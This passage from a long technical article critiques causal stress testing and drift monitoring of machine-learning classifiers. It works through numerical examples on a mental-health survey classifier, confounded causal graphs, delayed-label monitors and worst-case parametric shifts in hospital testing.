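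Something similar probably happened in the survey model. The share of simulated people who had sought treatment works out at 53% before the change and 50% at δ = −0.5, a small drop for a scenario about people giving up on treatment. An analyst could match that scenario more closely by lowering the chance of treatment only for people who report interference. In the example, if that chance falls from 78% to 70% and stays at 22% for everyone else, precision reaches the threshold, recall drops only to 76%, and the share treated falls from 50% to 46%.

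### Does the stress test add anything to feature importance?

Developers often rank a classifier's inputs by importance to decide which ones to monitor. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular method for this. It divides a prediction among the inputs by adding them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the prediction.

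Suppose a classifier's average prediction is 50%. For one employee, the prediction is 78% given only the answer about work interference, 60% given only family history, and 84% given both. Interference adds 28 points if it comes first and 24 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 26 points. Family history adds 10 or 6 points, so its value is 8. The two values add up to 34 points, the gap between 50% and 84%.

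To calculate a prediction "given only" some inputs, the analyst has to choose how to leave out the rest. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several methods, such as averaging over the missing input or replacing it with a baseline value. These methods can give different results.

Lafrance and colleagues calculated the average size of each input's SHAP value and then weakened the causal links of the five inputs with the largest averages by up to 50%.

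| Input | Mean SHAP value | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|
| Work interference | 2.06 | −0.28 |
| Family history of mental illness | 0.34 | none found |
| Knowledge of care options | 0.29 | none found |
| Employer's mental-health benefits | 0.28 | none found |
| Employer's resources on seeking help | 0.23 | none found |

They conclude that an input can be important without being a point of failure, and that correlational tools like SHAP cannot make this distinction. The table is weak evidence for this, because work interference has a SHAP value six times that of any other input, so a developer who looked only at SHAP would also have singled it out. The evidence would be stronger if an input with a low SHAP value had a breaking point, or if two inputs of similar importance differed in whether they had one.

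The size of the simulated changes also makes this result more likely. The method weakens every link by the same percentage, so even halving a weak link is a small change. The researchers did not test whether the classifier would fail if one of the weaker links grew stronger or reversed. They also left out gender and willingness to talk to coworkers, which are direct causes of treatment in their graph.

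Even so, a SHAP value describes how much the predictions depend on an input, but it doesn't give the breaking point, which is how far the input's relationship to the outcome can change before precision becomes unacceptable.

### Comparison with shuffled answers

A simpler way to test robustness is to shuffle one input. The analyst randomly reassigns some of the answers about work interference to other people. The overall distribution of answers stays the same, but the shuffled answers are no longer related to a person's treatment or other answers.

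At each step, Lafrance and colleagues shuffled another 5% of the answers or, in the causal simulation, weakened the link by 2.5%. At the last step, precision was 0.545 with shuffling and 0.688 with the weaker link. They say precision fell further with shuffling because shuffling destroys correlations indiscriminately, and they consider the causal simulation more realistic.

However, the final step compares a link that is half as strong with one that is gone. Comparing the halved link with half of the answers shuffled is fairer, though still only approximate:

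| Change | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Link weakened by 50% | 0.688 | 0.710 |
| 50% of answers shuffled | 0.701 | 0.707 |
| 100% of answers shuffled | 0.545 | 0.560 |

The first two rows are almost the same, so for this input and classifier, shuffling half of the answers would have given about the same warning without a causal graph.

The two methods still simulate different events. Shuffling can create combinations of answers that no real person would give, and it breaks the links between work interference and the other inputs. It would be a reasonable model of a software fault that attached answers to the wrong employees, but not of people losing faith in treatment, because that does not change the relations among the inputs.

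### Three checks on the simulator

Before changing anything, Lafrance and colleagues checked that the simulated data resembled the survey. They began with the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables varies together. They measured the mismatch between the real and simulated matrices with the root mean square error of approximation:

RMSEA = √( max(0, (χ² − df) / (df · (N − 1))) )

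Here χ² grows with the mismatch, N is the number of respondents, and df is the model's degrees of freedom, which penalises models with many adjustable parameters. Zero indicates a close fit. The survey model scored 0.068, which is below the researchers' limit of 0.08 but above the 0.06 limit common in psychometrics.

They then compared each variable's distribution separately, using the KS test for numeric variables and Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, for categorical ones. Every variable passed. However, when they later compared 21 simulated batches with the reference data, the KS test gave a p-value below 0.05 for age in eight batches. The scenario does not affect age, so the simulated ages were probably slightly inaccurate from the start.

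The third check was predictive consistency. A classifier trained on real data should do about as well on simulated people as on real people it has not seen. The XGBoost model had a precision of 0.796 on both.

The researchers also tried the procedure on LUCAS, a small artificial data set with a known causal graph. The PC algorithm recovered the graph exactly, and the simulator passed all three checks. This result is good evidence that the software works when its assumptions hold, but it cannot show that those assumptions hold for the survey.

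### Opposite graphs that fit the same data

All three checks compare the simulator with data from before the change, so a simulator can pass them all and still be wrong about what happens afterward. A stress test depends on those post-change predictions.

In the company example, interference with work may lead people to seek treatment, or treatment may come first and make people more likely to recognise that their mental health affects their work. In a model of the second kind, half of the employees seek treatment, and 78% of those and 22% of the others report interference. This model generates exactly the same data as the one in which interference leads to treatment.

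Suppose an extreme workload makes everyone's mental health interfere with their work. The classifier predicts treatment for everyone who reports interference, so it now flags the whole company.

| | Interference → treatment | Treatment → interference |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who report interference | 50% | 50% |
| Treated, among those who report it | 78% | 78% |
| Treated, among the others | 22% | 22% |
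| Precision before the change | 78% | 78% |
| Precision after the change | 78% | 50% |

In the first model, the workload drives more people to treatment and precision holds up. In the second, the workload has no effect on treatment, so precision drops to the overall treatment rate. The covariances, the individual distributions and the classifier's score before the change are identical in both models, so none of the three checks can distinguish them, even with a larger survey.

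Weichwald and Peters call such models observationally equivalent but not interventionally equivalent. In their example with three numeric variables, two models imply the same joint distribution. If an experimenter sets the first variable to 3, the average of the second stays at 0 in one model and moves to 1.5 in the other. Both models predict the same results for every intervention on the third variable, so whether the wrong graph matters depends on which change the analyst wants to simulate. They add that both models fit any sample equally well, so starting values or rounding errors might determine which one a fitting program returns.

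*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for almost every structural causal model, a neural model can match the observed data perfectly and still predict the effects of interventions incorrectly, however large or flexible the network is. To predict these effects correctly, the analyst has to add assumptions about the causal structure, for example in the form of a graph.

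*The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) makes the best case for fidelity checks, arguing that if a simulator is accurate where people can check it, its other predictions become more credible. The argument requires an explicit assumption that the simulator works equally well under conditions nobody has observed. In the company example, that assumption is true for only one of the two models, and the data do not show which.

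### Using real interventions to choose between models

To distinguish the two models, the company could reduce the workload of randomly chosen teams and see whether fewer of their members seek treatment. The number should fall if interference leads to treatment, but not if treatment leads to interference.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure. The analyst starts with a set of models that all fit the observed data and looks for an intervention on which they disagree and whose cost is within a set limit. The analyst then carries out that intervention on the real system and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. This repeats until the remaining models agree on every intervention within the limit. If the original set included the true model, the remaining models'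 predictions for those interventions are all correct.

The researchers tested this on neural networks that read images of handwritten digits whose ink colour varied with their size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks disagreed with labels based on the digits' shapes in 26% of cases. The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to identify what a network was responding to.

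The guarantee fails if the true model is missing from the original set. In one test, the networks bypassed a component that every candidate model relied on. The procedure still issued guarantees about that component, and 20 random additional edits refuted 69% of them. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) describes a similar limit for a method that tests a simulator against a program searching for its errors. At best, such a test certifies the simulator only for the kinds of intervention the test covers.

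Images are easy to edit, but an experiment on workers or patients may be slow, expensive or unethical. So hospitals and lenders will have no experimental data for many of the changes they would want to simulate.

### Four graphs that share the tested arrow

Lafrance and colleagues acknowledge that many graphs can fit the same survey, so they repeat the Self Help scenario on three alternative graphs, obtained by raising the PC algorithm's significance level and changing the experts' constraints. A higher significance level generally leaves more arrows in the graph.

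| Graph | Significance level | Constraints | Breaking point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.05 | all | −0.35 |
| A | 0.10 | age and gender have no causes | −0.35 |
| B | 0.20 | none | −0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | treatment influences employer benefits | −0.40 |

The breaking points differ by no more than the simulation's random noise. Lafrance and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the classifier and does not depend on the details of the data-generating model. Graph C is deliberately implausible, since an employee's treatment is unlikely to determine the company's benefits.

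The scenario shrinks the coefficient of work interference in the equation for treatment, so it can only run on a graph with an arrow from interference to treatment. All four graphs must therefore have that arrow. The researchers varied the rest of the graph but kept the most important assumption, that work interference affects treatment. The backwards arrow in graph C is a different one.

The agreement between the graphs is also less surprising than it looks. If a classifier depends mainly on one input, its breaking point depends mainly on its initial precision, the threshold and the strength of that link, so the other arrows could differ a great deal without changing it much. The two-group example has no other variables, and its breaking point of −0.33 falls in the middle of the range.

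The result is partly defensible. In the example, weakening the reversed arrow by a third also lowers precision to 70%, because the two variables become less closely associated either way. The researchers make a related point in a footnote, arguing that the weakness is worth knowing about even if the direction is uncertain. So the warning that the classifier depends heavily on work interference probably still holds, but the loss of precision can no longer be linked to a particular event. With the reversed arrow, the same loss would mean that treated people had become less likely to report interference, which has a different cause and a different remedy.

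Another argument in the footnote is that the survey's wording supports the chosen causal direction, which is debatable. The survey asks whether people have ever sought treatment and whether their condition interferes with their work now, so for many respondents the treatment may have come first.

### Causes that the data leave out

A third model fits the company's data. Suppose that half of the employees have a mental-health condition, which the company does not record. Of these, 87% report interference and 87% have sought treatment, while both figures are 13% for the other employees. Interference and treatment do not affect each other. Even so, 78% of the employees who report interference have sought treatment, compared with 22% of the rest. If the workload makes everyone report interference, precision drops to 50%, as it did with the reversed arrow.

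This possibility is realistic for the OSMI survey. The question about work begins "If you have a mental health condition", but none of the 23 variables records whether the respondent has one. Someone without a condition has little reason to answer the question or seek treatment. Some of the link between the two answers must therefore come from this missing variable, so the data violate the assumption that every common cause is included. Lafrance and colleagues mention FCI, an alternative algorithm that allows for hidden causes but produces less specific graphs.

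A hidden common cause can reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In a simulated example from *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (2026), a regression explained about 90% of the variation in an outcome and implied that raising the input by 2 would lower the outcome by 1.94. In the model that generated the data, the same increase would raise the outcome by 4, but a common cause of the input and the outcome made their association negative.

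*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) shows how a hidden cause can make a bad simulator look better than a good one. In its example, engineers check a car simulator against records from a fleet. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid. Drivers who know their pads are old avoid braking hard, so hard braking works every time in the records, which don't include the age of the pads. A simulator that ignores skidding therefore matches the records, while an accurate one does not.

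They therefore propose using records to refute simulators instead of certifying them. Suppose that 60% of patients received a drug and 70% of those recovered. Nobody knows how many of the other 40% would have recovered with the drug, but the share must be between none and all of them. If everyone had received it, the recovery rate would have been between

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0 = 42% and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 82%

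The test rules out a simulator that predicts 90%, whatever the hidden causes are, but can't determine whether one that predicts 60% is right. The range is as wide as the share of patients who did not receive the drug, so the test rules out few predictions about rare treatments.

This test is also of little use for the kind of simulator that Lafrance and colleagues build. Any structural causal model that reproduces the records exactly will make predictions within these limits, because the same arithmetic applies to its simulated patients. The test is more useful for simulators based on other knowledge, such as the model of human physiology that Cornish and colleagues compared with intensive-care records.

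For the same reasons, an analyst should not accept the suggestion by Lafrance and colleagues to treat their robustness estimates as a lower bound. In the company example, a simulator with the arrow from interference to treatment predicts that precision will stay at 78% under the extreme workload. If either of the other models is correct, precision will fall to 50%, so the simulator greatly overstates the classifier's robustness.

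### Linear equations and missing scenarios

The simulator's equations are linear, although the classifier can be of any complexity. Suppose that employer benefits encourage treatment only among people who report interference. An equation with a single coefficient for benefits would spread the effect over everyone. A decision-tree model trained on real data could learn the true pattern, but the simulated data would not contain it. A large error of this kind should lower the classifier's score on simulated data, and in the OSMI case the score barely changed. A small error, or one that matters only after the drift, could go unnoticed.

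Linearity also limits the kinds of drift the method can represent. Respondents could say that their condition interfered with their work often, sometimes, rarely or never. Multiplying the link by (1 + δ) weakens it by the same proportion at every level. But people with mild problems might give up on treatment while those with severe problems continue to seek it.

The formula cannot create a new link either, because multiplying a coefficient of zero by (1 + δ) still gives zero. In the survey model, no causal path leads from company size to treatment. If insurers began to cover therapy only for employees of large companies, company size would affect treatment, but no value of δ would simulate this change. An analyst who thought of this possibility could add an arrow by hand and guess its strength.

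The hard part is often thinking of which changes to test. A breaking point applies to one scenario, and "none found" in the results for family history means only that the classifier did not break under one kind of change. Two changes that are harmless separately might cause a failure together. An analyst can alter several coefficients at once, but ten links with 21 settings each give about 17 trillion combinations. An automatic search can cover more of these than a person could, but only for variables already in the model. It could not test the closure of the only clinic near a large employer, because the survey did not ask where people get treatment.

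## Both approaches applied to the same simulated change

Unlike a drift monitor, a stress test covers only the changes that someone thought of in advance. Lafrance and colleagues tried both on their Self Help scenario, in which work interference gradually loses its influence on whether employees seek treatment. They ran several monitors on the 21 batches of 500 simulated employees, over which precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. They conclude that the stress test exposes weaknesses that standard monitors cannot detect, but their detailed results support a narrower claim.

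### Input monitors on the Self Help data

Three kinds of monitor compared each batch with reference data. One calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence of each variable and raised an alarm if it exceeded 0.1. Another applied the KS test. The third used PCA with five components and raised an alarm if the reconstruction error was more than three standard deviations above its average on the reference data.

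| Monitor | Steps with an alarm, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, work interference only | 0 |
| KS test at the 5% level, work interference only | 0 |
| PCA reconstruction error | 0 |
| KS test at the 5% level, any of the 22 inputs | 9 |
| Largest Jensen–Shannon divergence among the 22 inputs | 14 |

Lafrance and colleagues also tested the treatment variable, which an input monitor would not have because it is the label. Its p-value dropped to 0.004 at δ = −0.30, although they state that these p-values stayed well above 0.05 throughout.

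The zeros in the table were inevitable, because the scenario leaves all 22 inputs unchanged. The researchers ran no scenario that changes the inputs, so the results do not show whether the PCA monitor would ever raise an alarm.

For the same reason, all 14 divergence alarms were false. Lafrance and colleagues attribute them to sampling noise across 22 variables. But for a question with five possible answers, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 0.001 in a sample of 500, a hundredth of the alarm level. A more likely cause is a variable that has many bins with few observations, or one that the simulator reproduces imperfectly, and age could have both problems.

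Whatever the cause, a monitor that raises an alarm in two batches out of three is badly calibrated. Since the inputs never changed, the 21 batches can serve as drift-free samples for setting its threshold. The highest divergence among them was 0.158, so a threshold of 0.16 would have given no alarms. A Bonferroni correction for 22 inputs would also have removed the KS alarms, because it lowers the cut-off to 0.0023 and the smallest p-value was 0.006. Properly calibrated, these monitors would have raised no alarms, which is the correct result when P(X) is stable.

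### A monitor with delayed labels

Lafrance and colleagues also ran a performance monitor, which raised an alarm when a batch's precision was more than five points below the first batch's. They assumed 300 new people a day, so each step represented 1.7 days and the whole simulation about five weeks.

| Label delay | Delay in steps | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | δ = −0.15 |
| One week | 4 | δ = −0.25 |
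| One month | 18 | none during the simulation |
| One year | 219 | none during the simulation |

The one-month result depends on when the simulation stops. With a delay of 18 steps, the monitor ends the simulation with labels for only the first three batches, in which the link was at most 5% weaker. Four steps (about a week) later, the labels for the batch with δ = −0.15 would have arrived and set off the alarm.

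The speed of the drift is an assumption too. In the simulation, the link loses half its strength in five weeks, which is very fast for a change in attitudes to mental-health care. If the same change took two years, δ would move by about 0.02 a month, and with a one-month delay the alarm would come at a δ of about −0.17 instead of −0.15. A one-year delay would still be serious, because the alarm would come at about −0.40.

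Even the instant-label result was partly due to luck. A straight line fitted to all 21 precision values shows a fall of about four points at δ = −0.15 and reaches five points only at about −0.2. After its first alarm, the monitor gave no alarm for three steps because precision had recovered. With about 280 flagged people in each batch, this rule would give a false alarm in roughly 7% of comparisons between two drift-free batches. A CUSUM chart would have been a stronger monitoring method for this comparison.

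### What counts as detection by a stress test

The stress test column in the same results has a tick at every step from δ = −0.35 onward. These ticks mark the steps beyond a breaking point that the researchers had already calculated, so they are not detections. In a real company, nobody would know the current value of δ. To estimate it, staff would have to compare work interference with treatment among recent employees, which requires the same delayed labels that the performance monitor uses. Even if the ticks counted as detections, the stress test would flag the change later than the monitor that has a one-week delay.

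The stress test's real advantage is that it is run before deployment. Lafrance and colleagues say it doesn't depend on labels, but that is true only of new labels. They fitted the treatment equation to survey answers about treatment, and a lender with no repayment records could not fit an equivalent equation for defaults.

A more basic problem is that the stress test could not have done worse than drift monitoring in this comparison, because the same simulator produced both the breaking point and the drift that supposedly follows it. The prediction is therefore tested against the equations that produced it. If those equations misrepresent real employees, the experiment would not reveal the error.

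An experiment can also make monitors look more effective than they would be in practice. In the card-payment study described earlier, Solozobov compared each altered window with an unaltered copy, which a bank would not have. The combined score also declines without drift, because half of its weight depends on how recent and complete the labels are. It fell from 0.75 to 0.61 between the first two unaltered windows. The first window with added noise scored 0.65, which an operator could easily mistake for the normal effect of ageing labels.

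### Designing a fair comparison

In a fair comparison, the researchers would run the stress test before deployment and record its predictions, including the expected performance in each scenario. They would then wait for a real shift, or use later records that were not used to build the simulator. Once the labels arrived, they could measure how much each mechanism had changed and look up the stress test's prediction for a change of that size. For example, the two-group model of employees predicts a precision of 73% when the link is 20% weaker. If the link weakened by 20% and precision was 60%, that would count against the model.

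The monitors would run on the same records, with thresholds set on drift-free data so that each gives, say, one false alarm a year. Otherwise, a badly calibrated monitor can appear to detect drift quickly. The divergence monitor above raised its first alarm at δ = −0.05, long before the monitor with instant labels, but only because it was raising alarms most of the time.

The test cases should also include harmless shifts. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) used images from two outside sites to study a model that distinguishes tumour from normal tissue. The inputs at both sites differed greatly from the original data. AUROC fell by about 0.25 in all 20 batches at one site but did not drop substantially at the other. An input monitor would raise an alarm at both sites. Even a stress test that rated every classifier as fragile would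 be right about the site where AUROC fell, so the other site is more informative.

Both approaches should also have to beat simpler predictions, such as assuming that performance will not change. *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance* (El-Hay, Reps and Yanover, 2025) offers another possible baseline, a method that predicts a model's performance on an outside data source from that source's summary statistics.

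Suitable records are hard to find. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) describes public medical data covering several hospitals as scarce, with the eICU collection of intensive-care records a rare exception. Businesses may have better records when they cause the shift themselves. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a case in which models that predict which customers will leave lost about 7% of their performance after a campaign changed customers' behaviour. A company planning such a campaign could simulate its effects in advance and check the forecast afterwards.

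### Simulated failures checked against real images

Some recent studies carry out part of this design, mostly with images. Killeen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling*, built a program that generates full-body CT scans of artificial patients with a chosen sex, age, height and weight. They used it to test two neural networks that estimate body fat and muscle as percentages of body mass.

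The researchers had deliberately trained these networks on patients whose body volume was a good predictor of the correct label, then tested the networks on real patients for whom body volume was misleading. For comparison, they tried to predict the failure by reweighting the original patients to resemble the new ones.

| Average error, in percentage points | Body fat | Muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients like those in training | 1.20 | 1.43 |
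| Real patients with a misleading clue | 3.66 | 5.54 |
| Reweighting's prediction for the second group | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| Artificial patients representing the second group | above 3 | above 3 |

Killeen and colleagues regard an average error above three points as significant, so the artificial patients correctly predicted both failures, while reweighting predicted neither because the clue had worked for all the patients available to reweight.

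This is better evidence than checking a simulator only against its own output, since the errors on real scans could have differed from the prediction. But the researchers created the shift, so they knew what it was. To match the real errors closely, they had to discard artificial patients who did not fit the bias they had built in, which a hospital facing an unknown bias could not do. The generator also has no causal graph, and the networks estimate quantities instead of classifying patients.

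*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, using driving models that label every part of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. It scores each model on clear photographs with computer-made damage, such as artificial snow or blur, and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Across models, the average scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.76.

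| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow worked well even though it looks little like real snow. An analyst therefore cannot judge a scenario by how realistic it looks, and success with one scenario is weak evidence that another will work.

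The correlations also measure only whether the models that cope best with artificial weather cope best with real weather, not how far a given model's score will drop. Some of the agreement may arise because better models tend to do better on both sets.

### Rebuilding a change from the records of a data pipeline

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) come closest to a fair test on tabular data in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. They base their scenarios on changes that monitoring has already found, and distinguish a change in the population from a fault in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a classifier's inputs. They reproduce both on old labelled records, score the classifier on the altered records and use that score to estimate its current performance.

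One example is a music-streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may drop because subscribers have lost interest, or because the software fails to match some of them to their activity and records zero. Only the loss of interest makes them more likely to leave. Reweighting assumes that the population has changed. Its estimate of F1 was off by 1 point when the researchers simulated a loss of interest, but by 16 points when they simulated the software fault. Assuming no change would have given errors of 12 points for the loss of interest and 9 points for the fault.

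The main experiments used the 12 data sets in the TableShift benchmark, along with records of streaming subscribers, taxi trips and loans. The populations differed naturally between the old and new records, and the researchers added the pipeline faults. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1, in points, when the fault was missing data.

| Data | Assume no change | Reweight only | Rebuild both changes |
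|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Streaming subscribers | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Loan defaults | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Rebuilding both changes usually gave the best estimates, but assuming no change gave a better estimate of the loan model's F1. The error on the streaming data was almost seven points, which is also too large to determine whether a classifier is just above or just below a safety threshold.

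The main experiments assume that staff have correctly identified every fault. In a further test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as the number of unidentified faults rose. The researchers did not test what happens when staff identify the wrong fault. Because the faults were simulated, the study provides little evidence of how often staff could identify and reproduce a real one.

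### A fault that no scenario covered

The Self Help scenario suits a stress test because it doesn't change the inputs. A monitor is better suited to some other changes. In the employee survey, people without a mental-health condition can leave the question about work interference blank, and Lafrance and colleagues treat a blank as a separate answer. Suppose 20% of people leave it blank and another 20% answer "never". A software update then makes the question compulsory, and everyone who would have left it blank chooses "never". The classifier can no longer distinguish these people from employees who have a condition that never affects their work.

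No value of δ in the Self Help scenario represents this fault, which alters how the survey records an answer. An analyst could simulate it easily but would first have to expect it, whereas an input monitor can detect it even if no one expected it. If a blank counts as the lowest answer, the KS statistic is 0.20, and with 500 new responses the p-value is far below one in a million. At 300 people a day, the monitor would raise an alarm within two days, perhaps months before anyone knew who had sought treatment. An input monitor could also detect a scanner that begins to produce darker images.

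The Jensen–Shannon divergence for this fault is 0.086, so the alarm threshold of 0.1 that gave 14 false alarms would miss it.

Leest and colleagues followed a similar problem in the streaming data over 12 weeks, where labels took 37 days to arrive. They added five faults, including missing ages, altered payment codes and a change in monetary units, and used statistical tests on the pipeline's records to flag them. The size of a fault did not reliably indicate how much harm it did. In week 6, the software failed to retrieve many subscribers' profiles, but repairing this would have helped little, while correcting the payment codes would have helped most.

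In week 8, the classifier's performance dropped sharply, and the rebuilt tests did not predict it. The drop also occurred in the data without the added faults. The share of subscribers who left had almost doubled since the previous week, for reasons the researchers did not establish.

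## Searching for the most damaging plausible change

An analyst can describe a range of plausible changes, instead of hand-picking one scenario to test, and have a computer search for the change that harms the classifier most. If the classifier performs acceptably under that change, it will do so under every other change in the range.

If δ is a change, Δ the range of allowed changes and E_δ[ℓ] the classifier's average loss after the change, then

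worst-case loss = max over δ in Δ of E_δ[ℓ]

If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, this is the highest error rate in the range. A breaking point, by contrast, applies to only one kind of change.

### Adding a shift to the log-odds

Thams and colleagues call their version of Δ a parametric robustness set. The analyst chooses which mechanisms may change and adds a term, called the shift function, to the log-odds of each one. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)).) If the ordering of laboratory tests depends only on disease, the new mechanism is

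P_δ(order | disease) = σ(η(disease) + s(disease; δ))

Here η is the current log-odds of an order, s is the shift function, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds to a probability. All other mechanisms stay the same.

In their worked example, half the patients are ill. Clinicians test 73% of the ill patients and 27% of the healthy ones, which are log-odds of 1 and −1. The shift function is δ₀ + δ₁Y, where Y is 1 for ill patients and 0 for healthy ones, so δ₀ changes testing for everyone and δ₁ adds a change for the ill. If a budget cut lowers everyone's log-odds by 1, to 0 and −2, clinicians test 50% of the ill and 12% of the healthy.

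Log-odds make changes in rare and common events easier to compare. Adding 10 percentage points to a 60% chance is a modest change, but adding them to a chance of 1 in 10,000 multiplies it by about a thousand. The log-odds shift that raises 60% to 70% would raise 1 in 10,000 to only about 1.6 in 10,000. Clinicians can still give the range as overall testing rates, because each value of δ₀ corresponds to exactly one such rate.

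The percentage changes that Lafrance and colleagues applied to a regression coefficient can be written as a shift function. A shift function can also create a new causal link, which their percentage changes could not, by including a variable that previously had no influence on the mechanism. The new arrow must not create a loop in the graph.

### Reweighting the old records

The hospital can estimate the effect of the budget cut from records it already has. It gives each patient a weight, which is the new probability of what the clinician did divided by the old one:

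w = P_δ(order | disease) / P(order | disease)

The table applies this to 1,000 patients. The last column follows from the example's test results, which average 0.5 in ill patients and −0.5 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier trained on the old data labels every untested patient healthy and labels a tested patient ill unless the result is below −1.

| Patients | Number | New ÷ old probability | Weight | Number after weighting | Classified correctly |
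|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, tested | 366 | 0.5000 / 0.7311 | 0.68 | 250 | 93% |
| Ill, not tested | 134 | 0.5000 / 0.2689 | 1.86 | 250 | 0% |
| Healthy, tested | 134 | 0.1192 / 0.2689 | 0.44 | 60 | 31% |
| Healthy, not tested | 366 | 0.8808 / 0.7311 | 1.20 | 440 | 100% |

Accuracy falls from 75% to 69%. There are still 500 ill patients after weighting, because ordering fewer tests does not change who is ill. But the classifier misses many more of them, because it treats the lack of a test order as a sign of health.

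To find the worst case, a computer could repeat this calculation for many values of δ. This becomes difficult with many parameters, because the loss can have several peaks and the search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Large weights also cause a problem by letting a few records dominate the estimate. In the example, the 1,000 weighted records carry about as much information as 840 unweighted ones, which is acceptable. But if the analyst raises the average of a normally distributed variable such as age by two standard deviations, 1,000 weighted records carry only about as much information as 18 unweighted ones.

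### A quadratic approximation

Thams and colleagues avoid most of this by approximating the loss with a quadratic function of δ:

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀg + ½ δᵀHδ

The gradient g is the slope of the loss at δ = 0, and the Hessian H is its curvature. Both come from the original data without any weights. For a single shift δ in the log-odds of a yes-or-no variable W, whose mechanism depends on Z,

g = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)]

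H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W|Z])² | Z)]

In the hospital example, W is the test order and Z is disease. The gradient measures whether, among patients with the same disease status, the classifier makes more mistakes on those who had a test ordered. The squared term in the Hessian is large when the clinician's decision was unusual for that kind of patient, such as not testing someone who was ill. If mistakes are concentrated in these cases, the Hessian is positive, and a large enough change in either direction will raise the error rate.

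For the error rate in the example, g is −0.024 and H is 0.074. Lowering the log-odds by 1 should therefore raise the error rate from 25.2% to 25.2 + 2.4 + 3.7 = 31.3%. The true figure is 30.8%.

| Change in log-odds | True error rate | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 26.2% | 26.5% |
| 0 | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| −1 | 30.8% | 31.3% |
| −2 | 39.1% | 44.7% |
| −4 | 48.0% | 93.7% |

The approximation is good for small changes and useless for very large ones. Its main advantage is speed, because standard programs can maximize a quadratic function within a fixed distance of zero, even with many parameters.

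### Which changes are plausible?

The answer depends heavily on the range the analyst allows. Thams and colleagues show this by narrowing the range for the hospital in three rounds, as an analyst might after showing each result to clinicians.

| Allowed changes | Worst case found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in testing | Every healthy patient tested, no ill patient tested | 16% |
| Any overall change, but δ₁ between −1 and 1 | Nobody tested | 50% |
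| The same shift for everyone, testing rate down by at most 20 points | Fewer tests in both groups | 69% |

No hospital would adopt the first policy, and few would adopt the second. The third is close to the budget cut above. A report that gave only the worst-case accuracy could therefore make the same classifier look hopeless or fairly robust. Reports should also describe the change that produces that accuracy, so clinicians can judge whether such a change could happen.

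Narrowing the range is also risky, because an analyst who keeps excluding changes until the result looks acceptable may exclude one that later happens. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss will be too optimistic if the range omits important real-world changes.

### A search over 31 parameters

They also tested the search on a classifier that predicts gender from images of faces, a task they do not endorse. An image generator trained on photographs of celebrities produced the faces from attributes such as age, baldness and glasses. They let the mechanisms for eight attributes change, with a separate shift for each combination of causes, for a total of 31 parameters. They limited the size of the shift, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters, to 2.

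The classifier's accuracy was 0.912 on the original distribution. It fell to 0.874 under the shift found with the quadratic approximation, and to 0.889 under the shift found by a direct search of the reweighted data. These are averages over 100 runs, each with a new validation set, and the approximation found the more damaging shift in 96 of them. The approximation took 0.01 seconds per run, and the direct search took 2.14.

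A typical shift made older women more likely to be bald (from 5% to 11%) and young women less likely to wear lipstick (from 92% to 87%). These small changes suggest which visual clues the classifier relies on. The researchers also drew 400 random shifts of the same size, and none lowered accuracy as much.

The direct search has a further problem. It looks for the shift with the worst estimated accuracy, so it tends to choose one for which the weights exaggerate the harm. The problem grows with the size of the allowed shift:

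| Size limit | True accuracy, approximate search | True accuracy, direct search | Direct search's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

At the largest limit, the direct search found a more damaging shift but underestimated accuracy under that shift by 47 points. The quadratic approximation also underestimated accuracy at that limit, by 18 points. The most reliable procedure was to find the shift with the approximation and then estimate its effect by reweighting. That estimate was off by about two points at a limit of 10.

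Because the researchers generated the faces, they could measure the true accuracy after each shift. They also gave the search the correct causal graph, so the experiment shows how well the search works when the graph is right, but not whether such a shift would happen in the real world.

### Worst-case subgroups

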